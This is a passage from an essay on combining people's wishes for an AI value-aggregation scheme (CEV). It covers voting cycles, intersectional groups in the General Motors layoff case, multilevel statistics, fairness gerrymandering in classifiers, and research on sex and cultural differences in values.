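The main objection to Miller's defence of cycles is that someone still has to stop the voting, and whoever controls the order can decide the result. For example, the chair could put two of the three options to a vote and then put the winner against the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both against nothing | nothing against the road alone | the road alone |
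| nothing against the road alone | the road alone against both | both |
| the road alone against both | both against nothing | nothing |

The option that enters last always wins. A chair from the southern old, who make up 16% of the population, could get everything they want and truthfully report that 64% of people voted for it. Tactical voting does not remove this power. If everyone looks ahead to the second vote, the three orders lead to both, nothing and the road alone respectively. Each order has a new winner, but the chair can still get any of the three outcomes by choosing the order.

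William Riker, an American political scientist, made the best-known version of this objection in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). He concluded that when the result depends on the order or method of voting, nobody can treat it as the will of the people. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014), an assessment of Riker's work and its applications, lists majority cycles and the dependence of results on the voting method among the main subjects of that research. Defenders of majority voting can answer that a cycle in preferences need not lead to endless votes, since a council can fix its procedure in advance and stop voting once the procedure is complete. A fixed procedure prevents the chair from changing the order for each decision, but the people who wrote it may still have decided who wins.

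Miller's argument also depends on people voting again. Old southerners can accept losing this year if they may be part of a majority next year. They have no such chance if someone combines people's wishes only once, for a decision that nobody can reverse.

Counting by groups can remove the cycle. In a size-weighted count by region, the north decides every vote, and 36 of its 60 residents are young people who want both projects. In a size-weighted count by age, the young decide every vote, and the same 36 people are a majority of the 60 young. Either way, building both projects beats every other option, and the chair can no longer change the result by changing the order of the votes. The two divisions cut fully across each other but lead to the same choice, which is the one option that 64 of the 100 people rank below building nothing.

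## Dividing by several attributes at once: intersectionality

When two divisions such as sex and language cut across each other, an obvious response is to use both at once. This produces intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes together, such as German-speaking women. The idea became well known through American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that courts overlooked Black women because they treated race and sex separately.

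### The layoffs at General Motors

In one of Crenshaw's cases, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. The facts come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the plant employed one Black woman, as a janitor. The company kept women off the assembly line except where it could always send them home after nine hours, citing Missouri laws on women's work. Some women made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none was Black. The company hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

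In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first, and the cuts reached people hired as far back as May 1968. Of the 155 Black women, all except the janitor lost their jobs. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination, since they could not have gained seniority in years when the company would not hire them.

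A federal district court rejected their case in 1976. It allowed a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It held that the seniority system could not have perpetuated sex discrimination, partly because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect. As Crenshaw points out, those women were white. The court accepted that the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against General Motors that did not deal with the seniority system. When the other judge refused, the court dismissed the whole action.

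The appeal judges did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. They upheld part of the dismissal on different grounds, after new Supreme Court decisions had protected neutral seniority systems even when they prolonged the effects of discrimination from before the Act. They sent the rest back to the lower court. Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts have allowed Black women to sue as Black women.

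The district court's test for sex discrimination was crude, because hiring any women at all counted in the company's favour. Comparing hiring rates is better but can still understate the harm. Suppose an employer hires 30% of the white men, white women and Black men who apply, and no Black women. If half the female applicants are Black, 15% of women get jobs, compared with 30% of men. If only a tenth of them are Black, 27% of women get jobs, and the gap nearly disappears even though the employer still rejects every Black woman. Comparing hiring rates by race understates the harm in the same way, because it averages Black women with Black men.

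Counting Black women separately can also work against them. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court doubted that she could represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman. She therefore had to rely on figures for Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two of them would have given the group its expected share of supervisors. The court did not accept such a small shortfall as evidence of discrimination.

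Crenshaw admits that these criticisms seem inconsistent, since one court harmed Black women by treating them like other women and another by treating them as different. She answers by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury can come from any direction or from several at once. Black women share some forms of discrimination with white women and others with Black men. They sometimes suffer both together, and sometimes a kind directed at Black women in particular, so no single grouping would suit every case.

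### Power and averages

Crenshaw's main claim, which concerns law and power, is that courts based their ideas of sex discrimination on white women's experience and of race discrimination on that of the most privileged Black people. Anyone disadvantaged in both ways then looked like an exception. As evidence, she compares the General Motors case with "reverse discrimination" suits by white men. Their claims also combine race and sex, since they do not allege discrimination against white women or Black men. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court rejected a white man's claim for combining the two.

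Another claim is purely statistical: a group's average can hide differences between its subgroups. This is true of any attributes, including blood type and month of birth, and requires no history of injustice. Either claim can hold without the other. Two subgroups might want opposite things even though neither has ever been at a disadvantage, and a court might wrong a group too small to show up in any statistics.

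Someone who combines wishes needs to distinguish the statistical claim from Crenshaw's argument. The statistical claim is a reason to look inside groups, but not a reason to divide them by race and sex rather than by other attributes. Crenshaw's argument is a reason to look at particular combinations of attributes, where law or custom has treated the people who have them differently. Those people don't necessarily want the same things. Black women laid off from the same plant, for example, might disagree about dogs, bridges and most other questions.

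### Four unanimous groups

Comparing groups one attribute at a time can miss a disagreement completely. Suppose a town of 100 people, divided equally by sex and by language, votes on a proposal.

| | French speakers | German speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 yes, 0 no | 0 yes, 25 no | 25–25 |
| Men | 0 yes, 25 no | 25 yes, 0 no | 25–25 |
| Total | 25–25 | 25–25 | 50–50 |

Women are evenly split on the proposal, and so are men, French speakers and German speakers. But all four intersectional groups, formed by combining sex and language, are unanimous. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that opinions on the proposal had nothing to do with sex or language, although the two together predict every vote.

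Let s be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let l be +1 for French speakers and −1 for German speakers. Each person's vote is then s × l, where +1 means yes and −1 means no. Among women, s is always +1, so their votes equal l and average zero. The votes also average zero among men, French speakers and German speakers.

The pattern extends to more attributes. If we add age, with a equal to +1 for the young and −1 for the old, and the vote is s × l × a in eight groups of equal size, then every group defined by one or two of the attributes is evenly split. Among French-speaking women, for example, the young all say yes and an equal number of old women all say no. The pattern is visible only in the eight groups defined by all three attributes. However many attributes someone has checked, another could in principle expose a disagreement that the earlier comparisons missed.

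Dividing the town into the four unanimous groups shows who disagrees with whom, but it does not settle the decision. Two groups want the proposal and two do not, so the group-first count is a tie, like the pooled count.

### Where to stop dividing

The regress objection to intersectional groups is that if a count by sex is suspect because it can hide differences between language groups, then a count by sex and language is suspect because it can hide differences between age groups, and so on. The district court raised an early version of this objection in the General Motors case, where it feared a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

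The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, often called cells. Thirty-three give 2³³, or about 8.59 billion, which is more than the world's 8.30 billion people in 2026. Many cells would then be empty, and if the attributes were detailed enough, most of the others would contain one person. If every occupied cell held one person, the grouped result would equal the pooled count, as the section on single questions explained.

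Long before that, small cells start to look more united than they are. A cell of one person is always unanimous. Three people who each choose between two options by tossing a coin all agree with probability 1/4, so if 1,024 cells each contained three such people, about 256 would be unanimous. Anyone who kept dividing until the groups agreed would find agreement even if opinions were unrelated to every attribute.

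One reply is to let a particular harm or question fix the groups. The plaintiffs in St. Louis sought protection for Black women, not for every combination of attributes. They pointed out that the company had almost never hired Black women and that it chose whom to lay off by date of hiring. There was little reason to divide the group further by age or religion, because 154 of the 155 Black women lost their jobs, so no large subgroup could have escaped. A workable rule would be to add an attribute only if there is reason to think it matters to the question, and to stop when further division no longer changes the answer by more than chance would.

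Such a rule works better for a complaint about the past than for a decision about the future. After the layoffs, the plaintiffs could see who had lost their jobs. Before a vote on the language of schooling, someone has to guess whether parenthood matters as much as mother tongue, and people will disagree. A procedure like CEV, which would cover every question at once, would have to regroup people for each one, and the result might then depend on how it divided the future into questions.

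The American philosopher Iris Marion Young gave a different reply in *Gender as Seriality* (1994). She borrowed the idea of a series from Jean-Paul Sartre, who used the example of people waiting for a bus. The bus service puts them in the same position, but they may have nothing else in common. They become a group in Sartre's sense only when they take up a shared purpose, such as complaining together when the bus fails to arrive. Young argued that women are a series because social rules about sexuality and the division of labour put them in related positions without giving them a common identity or aims.

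On this account, we can talk about women without finding something that all women share, so we need not keep dividing them until everyone in each group is alike. That answers the regress if the question is whether women are a real social category. It helps less if we need a sub-volition for women, because the members of a series need not want the same thing. If Young is right, a procedure that gives women one vote treats them as if they had already agreed on a purpose, though as a series they need not have one, like the people at the bus stop.

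### Borrowing information for small groups

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study health across many intersectional groups, and they address it with a statistical method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). According to *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a study of British data, Merlo introduced the name, and Evans and colleagues popularised the method's use for intersectional groups.

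NCRM's *Multilevel models to study intersectionality* describes the two steps of the analysis. The first model contains only the cells. It divides the variation between people into variation between cells and variation within them, and the share between cells shows how much we can learn about a person from their cell. The second model adds each attribute separately, for instance one fixed difference between men and women and another between income levels. Any remaining variation between cells must come from particular combinations of attributes.

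The method copes with small cells by combining each cell's average with information from all the others. As *Depressive symptoms, education, gender and history of migration* explains, this pulls the estimates for small cells towards the overall average, because extreme results in small cells are often due to chance. In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell of n people is

overall average + w × (cell average − overall average), where w = n/(n + (1 − v)/v)

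and v is the share of variation between cells. If v is 5%, then w = n/(n + 19). The cell's own average has a weight of 5% for a single person, 34% for ten people and 78% for 66 people.

The 53 cells in a Dutch study, *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age*, contained between one and 66 people each, and differences between cells accounted for 5.0% of the variation in mental health. The study cites simulations suggesting that the method can be reliable for cells of only five to ten people. *Health inequities in functional limitation among Mexican older adults*, which combined six attributes into 192 cells, recommends leaving out cells of five or fewer people. But this removes some of the people whom an intersectional analysis should make visible.

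A larger study gives a better idea of how much cells can explain. *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities* analysed a survey of about 10,650 university students in Germany between 2021 and 2023. The attributes included gender and whether a student was in the first generation of their family to attend university. Differences between cells accounted for 7.02% of the variation in depressive symptoms, 8.28% in cognitive stress and 6.14% in exhaustion. These shares are moderate by the usual standards of the field, but more than nine tenths of the variation was within cells, so two students with the same combination of attributes differed almost as much, on average, as two chosen at random.

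The town of 100 people is at the opposite extreme, as a comparison with two of the health studies shows:

| | Variation between cells | Part of this due to the separate attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Town of 100 people | 100% | 0% |
| Social participation of older adults | 13.14% | 85% |
| Mental health in the Dutch study | 5.0% | about 98% |

The second row comes from *The relationship and heterogeneity of family participation and social participation*, which also reviewed earlier health studies. In those studies, the median part due to the separate attributes was about 93%. Patterns that only combinations of attributes reveal, like the one in the town, therefore seem to be rare or weak in health data. Wishes may be different, because a political alliance could lead French-speaking women and German-speaking men to want the same things, while there is no reason for them to be alike in illness.

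Estimating a group's wishes in this way can misstate them. Suppose a cell of ten people is unanimously in favour of something that half the population wants. With v at 5%, the estimate for the cell is 50% + 0.34 × 50%, or 67%. This is a sensible correction if the ten are a sample from a much larger group. If they are the whole group and have all voted, nothing needs correcting, and the formula replaces part of their answer with other people's. The adjustment depends on how much cells differ in general, so in the town, where v is 100%, it would change nothing. It most distorts the wishes of an exceptional cell among many ordinary ones, and Black women at the St. Louis plant were arguably such a cell.

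The estimates also give small cells disproportionate influence, because v describes how much cells typically differ from one another, regardless of how many people each contains. In this respect, v resembles a count with one vote per group. If someone uses v to judge how divided a population is, a few tiny cells with unusual wishes can make the division look larger than it is for most people.

### Fairness gerrymandering

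Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to check automated decisions for discrimination. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers, programs that sort people into two classes, such as those who get a loan and those who do not. A common test requires the program to accept about the same proportion of men as of women, and of Black people as of white people. If a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a program that accepts every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man passes the test, because it accepts 50% of each sex and each race.

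This is the four-cell example with acceptance in place of a yes vote. Kearns and colleagues call the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. It can arise unintentionally, and in their experiments standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

Their remedy is to test a large family of overlapping groups. For each group, let α be its share of the population and β the difference between its acceptance rate and everyone's. A program satisfies the definition if

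α × β ≤ γ for every group in the family,

where γ is a tolerance that someone has to choose. In the example, men, women, Black people and white people all have β = 0. Each combination has α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, which gives 0.125, so the program fails if the tolerance is 0.1. A second version of the definition compares only mistakes, such as how often the program accepts people it should have rejected.

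Multiplying by α prevents tiny groups from failing the test by chance, but it can also let large harms to small groups pass. The St. Louis layoffs are an example if the test is applied to layoff rates instead of acceptance rates. Black women made up 1.8% of the workforce (α = 0.018), and their layoff rate was 99.4%, compared with 25.5% overall (β = 0.739). The product α × β is about 0.013, so the layoffs fail the test at a tolerance of 0.01 but pass at 0.02, and the mathematics doesn't determine which tolerance is right.

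The same test applies to a collective decision if we count people as accepted when they get what they want. If the town adopts the proposal, half of each sex and half of each language group are satisfied. Among the four intersectional groups, the rates are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. Rejecting the proposal would only swap the satisfied and dissatisfied groups, so the test doesn't determine what the town should have decided instead.

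Kearns and colleagues also explain why nobody can demand equal treatment for every possible group. Any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Likewise, any vote that is not unanimous disappoints everyone on the losing side. The groups therefore have to be defined by attributes recorded independently of the result, and they have to come from a family of groups with limited flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of people that the family can split in every possible way. This partly answers the regress objection, because it allows very many groups but rules out groups made to fit the outcome.

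### Why auditing is hard

Checking a program against the definition is called auditing. An auditor sees people's attributes and the program's decisions, and must either name a group that the program treats too differently or declare the program fair. With a few groups, the auditor only needs to calculate each group's acceptance rate. But ten yes-or-no attributes define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the whole population, because for each attribute a group can include only people with a yes, only people with a no, or both. With 33 attributes there are more than five quadrillion groups.

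Kearns and colleagues note that the amount of data needed to estimate all these rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but search time is a bigger obstacle. They prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels better than chance even though the available rules may all be imperfect.

The connection is easy to see when the program accepts half of all people. Suppose someone guesses that it accepts the members of one group and rejects everyone else. If the group's acceptance rate is above average, the proportion of correct guesses is

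1/2 + 2αβ.

For French-speaking women in the town, this gives 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/4. The guess is right about the 25 of them, who all said yes, and about the 50 people elsewhere who said no. If a group's rate is below average, the opposite guess has the same accuracy. The group with the largest violation therefore best predicts the decisions, and a fast method for finding either would find the other.

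Weak agnostic learning is hard even for rules that only combine attributes with "and". Under standard assumptions about computation, Kearns and colleagues conclude that for some populations no auditing method can always finish in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This result concerns the worst case, and methods without guarantees often work well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit and train classifiers on a data set about communities and crime. They covered every group definable by a weighted score on 18 protected attributes, and the trained classifiers still made useful predictions.

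Although such methods have succeeded in practice, they can still miss a mistreated group. When they do find one, anyone can confirm the result by counting. A claim that no intersectional group loses badly from a decision is therefore much harder to support than a claim that a particular group does.

### Overlapping groups in research from 2026

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often met the requirements for single attributes but left substantial violations in intersectional groups. It recommends intersectional audits in addition to the standard tests.

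Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2017, independently of Kearns and colleagues. A forecaster is calibrated if, when it gives people a 70% chance of something, about 70% of them turn out to have it. Multicalibration also requires this within every group in a given collection. Without it, forecasts could be right on average for women but too high for French-speaking women and too low for German-speaking women.

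*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this is harder than ordinary calibration when forecasts are made one after another. Over T rounds, the total error grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas ordinary calibration can keep it to a slightly smaller power of T. Ignoring constant factors, T^(2/3) means a total error of 10,000 over a million rounds, or an average of 1% per round. Halving that average would take eight times as many rounds.

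The difficulty can arise even when groups do not overlap, as in one of the paper's hard cases, which has only three groups. That case is hard because membership can depend on the forecast itself, as in a group of people whose forecasts are above 60%. The paper also proves nearly the same bound for groups that do not depend on forecasts, using a family of groups that grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

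Accurate forecasts for each group can also require a lot of data, even when there are few groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum number of people that a forecaster must learn from, again with a very small family of groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a similar result for more complicated statistics. For an error of at most ε, the minimum grows roughly as (1/ε)^(k+2), where k is the number of levels in the statistic. With two levels, halving the error multiplies the minimum by about sixteen.

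These results matter to anyone who predicts people's wishes instead of asking for them. A forecast that 70% of French-speaking women want a new school can be checked against a ballot, but no ballot records extrapolated volitions. An error in forecasting these volitions for just one intersectional group could therefore remain, however much data the forecaster had about present wishes.

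## Testing whether a group has a common will

A majority vote gives every group an answer, even if its members barely agree. In the building with three floors, a floor that votes two to one for dogs gives the same answer as a floor that votes for them unanimously. Anyone who treats a group's answer as its will should check how much its members agree. This check also shows whether the grouping can affect the result, because when groups are weighted by size, grouping changes the result only if people disagree within their groups.

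### Unanimous groups

Suppose every group is unanimous on a yes-or-no question, and each group's decision is weighted by its number of members. A group of 40 that wants yes adds 40 to the yes side, just as its members would if they were counted individually. The same is true of every group, so the weighted count has the same totals and the same winner as a count of all the individuals.

If a group is not unanimous, each outvoted person in effect moves from one side to the other, which changes the lead by two. So

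lead of yes in the grouped count = lead of yes in the pooled count + 2 × (outvoted no answers − outvoted yes answers).

For the five regions in the fifteen-person example, this gives −3 + 2 × (3 − 0) = +3, which is the regional result of 9–6. The partition affects the result only through the people who are outvoted in their groups, so any two partitions in which nobody is outvoted give the same result.

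The proof depends on weighting each group by its size. The groups of 1, 1 and 13 in the section on single questions were all unanimous, but with one vote per group, two people defeated thirteen. Unanimity also doesn't correct faults in the pooled count. If each of the five voters in the example of the bridge, the library and the car ban were replaced by a unanimous bloc of a million people, counting by bloc would give the same results as the pooled count. Three million of the five million people would still lose on two of the three questions.

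Groups are rarely unanimous, but the formula also shows how much they can disagree without any risk of reversing the pooled result. A reversal is possible only if the people on the winning side who are outvoted in their groups number more than half the winner's pooled lead. If the winner has a share p of all votes, its lead is 2p − 1, so these outvoted people must make up more than p − ½ of the population. For a reversal, the average agreement within groups, weighted by size, must therefore be below 1½ − p.

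| Pooled result | Average agreement that rules out a reversal |
|---|---|
| 51–49 | 99% |
| 55–45 | 95% |
| 60–40 | 90% |
| 70–30 | 80% |

### Agreement within groups and differences between them

There are two obvious tests of whether a group has a common will. One is the level of agreement, the share of members who want what the group decides. The other is the share of variation between groups, which health researchers use to judge how much a person's cell reveals about them. For yes-or-no answers, it is

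1 − (sum of n × q × (1 − q) over all groups)/(N × p × (1 − p)),

where n is a group's size, q is its share of yes answers, and N and p are the same figures for the whole population. The share is 100% if every group is unanimous and the groups do not all agree, and 0% if every group has the same proportion of yes answers.

A high share between groups does not guarantee that each group agrees, as a population of 100 shows.

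| Group | Yes | No | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| C | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| Total | 47 | 53 | |

About 66% of the variation lies between the groups, far more than in any of the health studies. The figure is high because A and B want opposite things. But C decides the result, and its members are almost evenly split. When each group's vote is weighted by its size, yes wins 60 to 40, although 53 of the 100 people want no.

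Thresholds are another problem. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, a difference between groups is large if it accounts for 14% of the variation in answers. If half of a population answers yes and there are two equal groups, this corresponds to 69% yes in one group and 31% in the other. Using this threshold would mean attributing to each group a will that nearly a third of its members oppose.

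Groups can also pass the test of agreement but fail the test of variation. If 95% of men and 95% of women want clean water, both groups have a clear will, but none of the variation is between the groups, so dividing the population by sex does no harm and serves no purpose. A group that fails the test of agreement may also contain smaller groups that pass it, as the women in the town with two languages did.

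### Men and women

The LessWrong commenter's first candidates for natural classes were men and women. *Sex differences in value priorities* (Schwartz and Rubel, 2005) combined 127 samples from 70 countries, with 77,528 people in all, who had rated how important ten basic values were as guiding principles in their lives. Men gave more importance to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction. Women gave more to benevolence and universalism and, less consistently, to security. The sexes did not differ on tradition or conformity.

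These differences were small. The median was 0.15 standard deviations and the largest, for power, was 0.32. Sex typically explained less of the variation in values than age did, and much less than culture.

Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, studied six preferences that economists use to explain behaviour. Their data came from a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. The survey's designers had chosen the questions that best predicted what people did in experiments with real money. To measure willingness to take risks, for instance, interviewers asked people to make five successive choices between a fixed payment and a lottery.

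Women were 0.106 standard deviations more altruistic than men, 0.064 more trusting and 0.055 more inclined to reward kindness. They were 0.129 less inclined to punish unkindness, 0.168 less willing to take risks and 0.050 less patient. All six differences were highly statistically significant, but with 80,000 people even a tiny difference is. Matsumoto et al. (2001) warn that statistical significance may not be useful for understanding individuals, and that people who read it as a meaningful difference can create stereotypes.

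The size of a difference is easier to judge from how much the two distributions overlap. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres 0.15 standard deviations apart, the curves cross halfway between the centres. The overlap is twice the area under one curve beyond the crossing point, or 2 × Φ(−0.075) ≈ 94%, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

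| Difference | Standard deviations | Overlap | Variation between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of ten values (Schwartz and Rubel) | 0.15 | 94% | 0.6% |
| Power (Schwartz and Rubel) | 0.32 | 87% | 2.5% |
| Risk taking (Falk and Hermle) | 0.168 | 93% | 0.7% |
| Patience (Falk and Hermle) | 0.050 | 98% | 0.06% |

Even a difference this small can give men and women opposite sub-volitions. Suppose the centres of their distributions on some value are 0.15 standard deviations apart, and people vote yes if they score above the point where the distributions cross. Then 53% of men and 47% of women vote yes. Counting by sex would put men in favour and women against, overruling 47% of each.

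The sex ratio is more uneven among people with extreme scores, which matters because CEV gives more weight to strong wishes. If there were equal numbers of men and women overall, 59% of people at least two standard deviations above the crossing point would be men, but 41% would still be women.

On this evidence, neither sex has common values that distinguish it from the other. But the evidence concerns general priorities, and a particular decision could divide the sexes much more sharply. A proposal to make only men liable for military service might do so even if men and women had identical values, because it would affect them differently. The tests therefore need to be repeated for each question a procedure has to decide.

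### Individualists and collectivists

The commenter's individualists and collectivists differ in their values by definition, but dividing people by a scale guarantees a difference only on that scale. If scores on individualism follow a bell curve and we divide people at the midpoint, the difference between the two halves accounts for about 64% of the variation in individualism. For a wish that has a correlation of 0.3 with individualism, it accounts for only about 6% of the variation (0.3² × 64%).

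The two classes may not form a partition. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) concluded in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* that individualism and collectivism, which researchers often treated as opposites, are better understood as separate dimensions. On the scales they reviewed, individualism centers on valuing personal independence and collectivism on a sense of duty to one's group, and a person can care about both. If the two were unrelated and we divided each at its median, a quarter of people would be high on both and another quarter low on both, so a procedure with only two classes would have to assign half the population arbitrarily.

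Oyserman and colleagues combined 83 studies that compared Americans or Canadians of European descent with other groups. Overall, European Americans were more individualistic and less collectivistic than others. But African Americans and Latinos were at least as individualistic as European Americans, and Japanese and Koreans were no more collectivistic. The Chinese were the only Asian group with large differences in both respects. More than 80% of the studies used undergraduates, so the results may not apply to the rest of each society.

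The choice of questionnaire also affects who counts as an individualist. Oyserman and colleagues found 27 distinct scales, 11 of which treated individualism and collectivism as opposite ends of one line. Only 15% of the scales for individualism included questions about competition and 22% about privacy, so a competitive person who cares little for privacy could be an individualist on one scale but not on another. In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, Fiske (2002) took their review as evidence against the two concepts, because small changes in scales or samples had produced very different results.

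People's scores may also depend on what they have just been thinking about. In some experiments, participants read a short paragraph and circled either words like "I" and "me" or words like "we" and "us", which made them think of themselves more as individuals or more as members of a group. Oyserman and Lee (2008) combined the results of such experiments and found moderate effects on how people thought and related to others, but only small effects on their values. Most people classed as individualists in the morning would therefore still be classed that way in the afternoon, though people near the dividing line could change groups.

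### Countries as groups

Much of the research on individualism compares countries, so one might use countries as the groups instead. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three data sets, each with a different way of measuring values. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The others used representative samples of 42,359 people from 19 European countries and 84,887 people from 62 countries worldwide. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture but differ between cultures.

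In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012), Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede compared average values in about 300 regions of 28 countries and found, by contrast, that regions mostly clustered with others in the same country. Few regions resembled a neighbouring country more than their own, which suggests that national borders do separate populations with different values.

The two findings are compatible because averaging cancels out most of the differences between individuals. Suppose 10% of the variation in a value lies between countries and 90% between people in the same country, with no regional differences. If a survey averages 200 people in each region, the individual variation shrinks to 90%/200 = 0.45%, while the variation between countries stays at 10%. Countries then account for 10/10.45, or about 96%, of the variation between regional averages. The regions would cluster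 almost perfectly by country, although two people from the same country would differ nearly as much as two people from different countries.

When combining wishes, the relevant variation is among individuals, because a group's decision outvotes individual members. Hofstede himself had warned against using national scores to explain individual behaviour. In his original data, from employees of one multinational company in 39 countries, Japanese workers became more individualistic within a few years.

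### People who want the same thing and cannot all have it

Agreeing about values is different from having compatible wishes. If ten people each want to be mayor, they value the same thing, but at most one of them can have it. If one person wants to collect old cars and another wants to grow roses, both can be satisfied even though they value different things.

A LessWrong contributor used this distinction to argue that humans have incompatible values. The argument began with the memoirs of two film celebrities, George Hamilton and Robert Evans, and a few similar books, in which the women seemed to want status for its own sake while the men used it to get other things, especially women. The contributor first called these values "female" and "male", but admitted to having done no survey and did not claim that they generally correlated with sex. At commenters' suggestion, the contributor renamed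 them "positional" and "non-positional". A positional value depends on rank, like having the longest yacht in the harbour, while a non-positional value depends on the thing itself, like having a yacht that is pleasant to sail.

The new labels define different groups, since a man who wants the longest yacht has a positional value, which the essay first called "female". The data on values do not support the old labels, because men gave more importance than women did to power, which in Schwartz's theory includes social status and prestige.

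According to the essay, satisfying non-positional values would be hard for an AI, but satisfying positional values would be impossible, because it could not raise one person's rank without lowering someone else's. Nor could it teach people to want something else, because its purpose would be to preserve what they wanted. The essay also rejects giving everyone the feeling of high status. It argues that if a mind is a computation, the competitive structure of a value is part of that value, so removing the structure leaves a different value. The essay concludes that the two kinds of preference are "as different as it is possible for preferences to be".

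Several people replied that status is not a single ranking. Someone with a second-rate collection of Fabergé eggs may decide that roses matter more, and pity the owner of the better eggs. Suppose 100 people each want to be in the top ten at something. Only ten can succeed if there is one ranking, but all 100 can if there are ten rankings with different people at the top of each, and each person cares most about the ranking in which they do well. The reply fails for anyone who wants to be admired by everybody, or who cares about the same ranking as everyone else.

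Others objected to the evidence because people who become famous are probably more interested in status than most, and fame may change what people want. The contributor had anticipated this and claimed that ordinary people do not reveal their real desires because they have no hope of fulfilling them. One commenter pointed out that this assumes what it needs to prove. Another reply was that once a CEV had extrapolated their wishes, people would understand that not everyone can have high status and might settle on a compromise.

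Even if the distinction is sound, it does not produce two natural classes in the commenter's sense, because the members of a natural class must have wishes that are compatible with each other's and incompatible with outsiders'. Suppose positional people want to rank in the upper half of the population, and non-positional people don't mind where they rank. In a population of 100 positional people, half must be disappointed. With 50 positional and 50 non-positional people, everyone can be satisfied. The positional people's wishes therefore conflict with each other but are compatible with those of the other group. A procedure that ascribed a common will to each group would still have to decide which of the positional people came first.

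One commenter proposed that any solution should do at least as well as dividing the universe into equal parts, arranging each part as one person wishes, and letting people trade. This division doesn't require finding a common will. But many people's wishes extend beyond their own part. A person who cares above all that nobody is tortured has no reason to accept a plan that gives each torturer a separate world.

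### Why present values do not settle extrapolated ones

All this evidence is about what people value now, but CEV would act on what they would want if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". Extrapolation could resolve today's disagreements or create new ones.

Comparisons between countries suggest that the gap between groups depends on their circumstances. Falk and Hermle tested two predictions about the differences between men's and women's preferences. If gender roles cause the differences, they should be smaller in richer and more equal countries, where traditional roles are weaker. If people need resources and independence to develop their own preferences, the differences should be larger in those countries. Falk and Hermle found that they were larger for all six preferences. An index of the differences had a correlation of 0.67 with the logarithm of national income per person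 and 0.56 with gender equality.

A newer analysis supports only part of this result. Cerioli and Formozov (2024), in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences*, reproduced the main figures from the same survey, although they lacked the data on education and household income. They criticised the index of gender equality that Falk and Hermle had built because it counted women's participation in the labour force three times, once directly and twice through other indexes. When they used established indexes instead, the link with economic development remained, but the link with gender equality became weak once they took development into account.

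Research on basic values is consistent with the original study. *Cross national variation in the size of sex differences in values* used 25 representative national samples and students from 68 countries. The results supported the prediction that sex differences in benevolence, universalism, power, achievement and stimulation increase with gender equality.

None of these studies followed the same people as their circumstances changed, and extrapolation would give people knowledge and time to think, not a higher income. But the studies do show that a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between men and women is not fixed. A procedure that found a small difference between the sexes now could find a larger or smaller one after extrapolation.

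Armstrong's post *CEV* gives a more general reason to expect divergence. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their ideologies predict little about their daily conduct, more about how they vote, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Armstrong expects each one's paradise to be hell for the others. If extrapolation moves people from everyday decisions towards ultimate ideals, their present agreement is a poor guide to what they would end up wanting.

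Someone replying in the thread questioned that last step. They suggested that extrapolation could model what the Christian would want in concrete situations that the Christian would live through, if the Christian expected the same consequences as the AI does. It would not need to ask for a verbal ideal, or tell the Christian that God does not exist and record an angry response. This approach might keep more of the everyday agreement, though the person was unsure how to balance people's considered statements against their urges.

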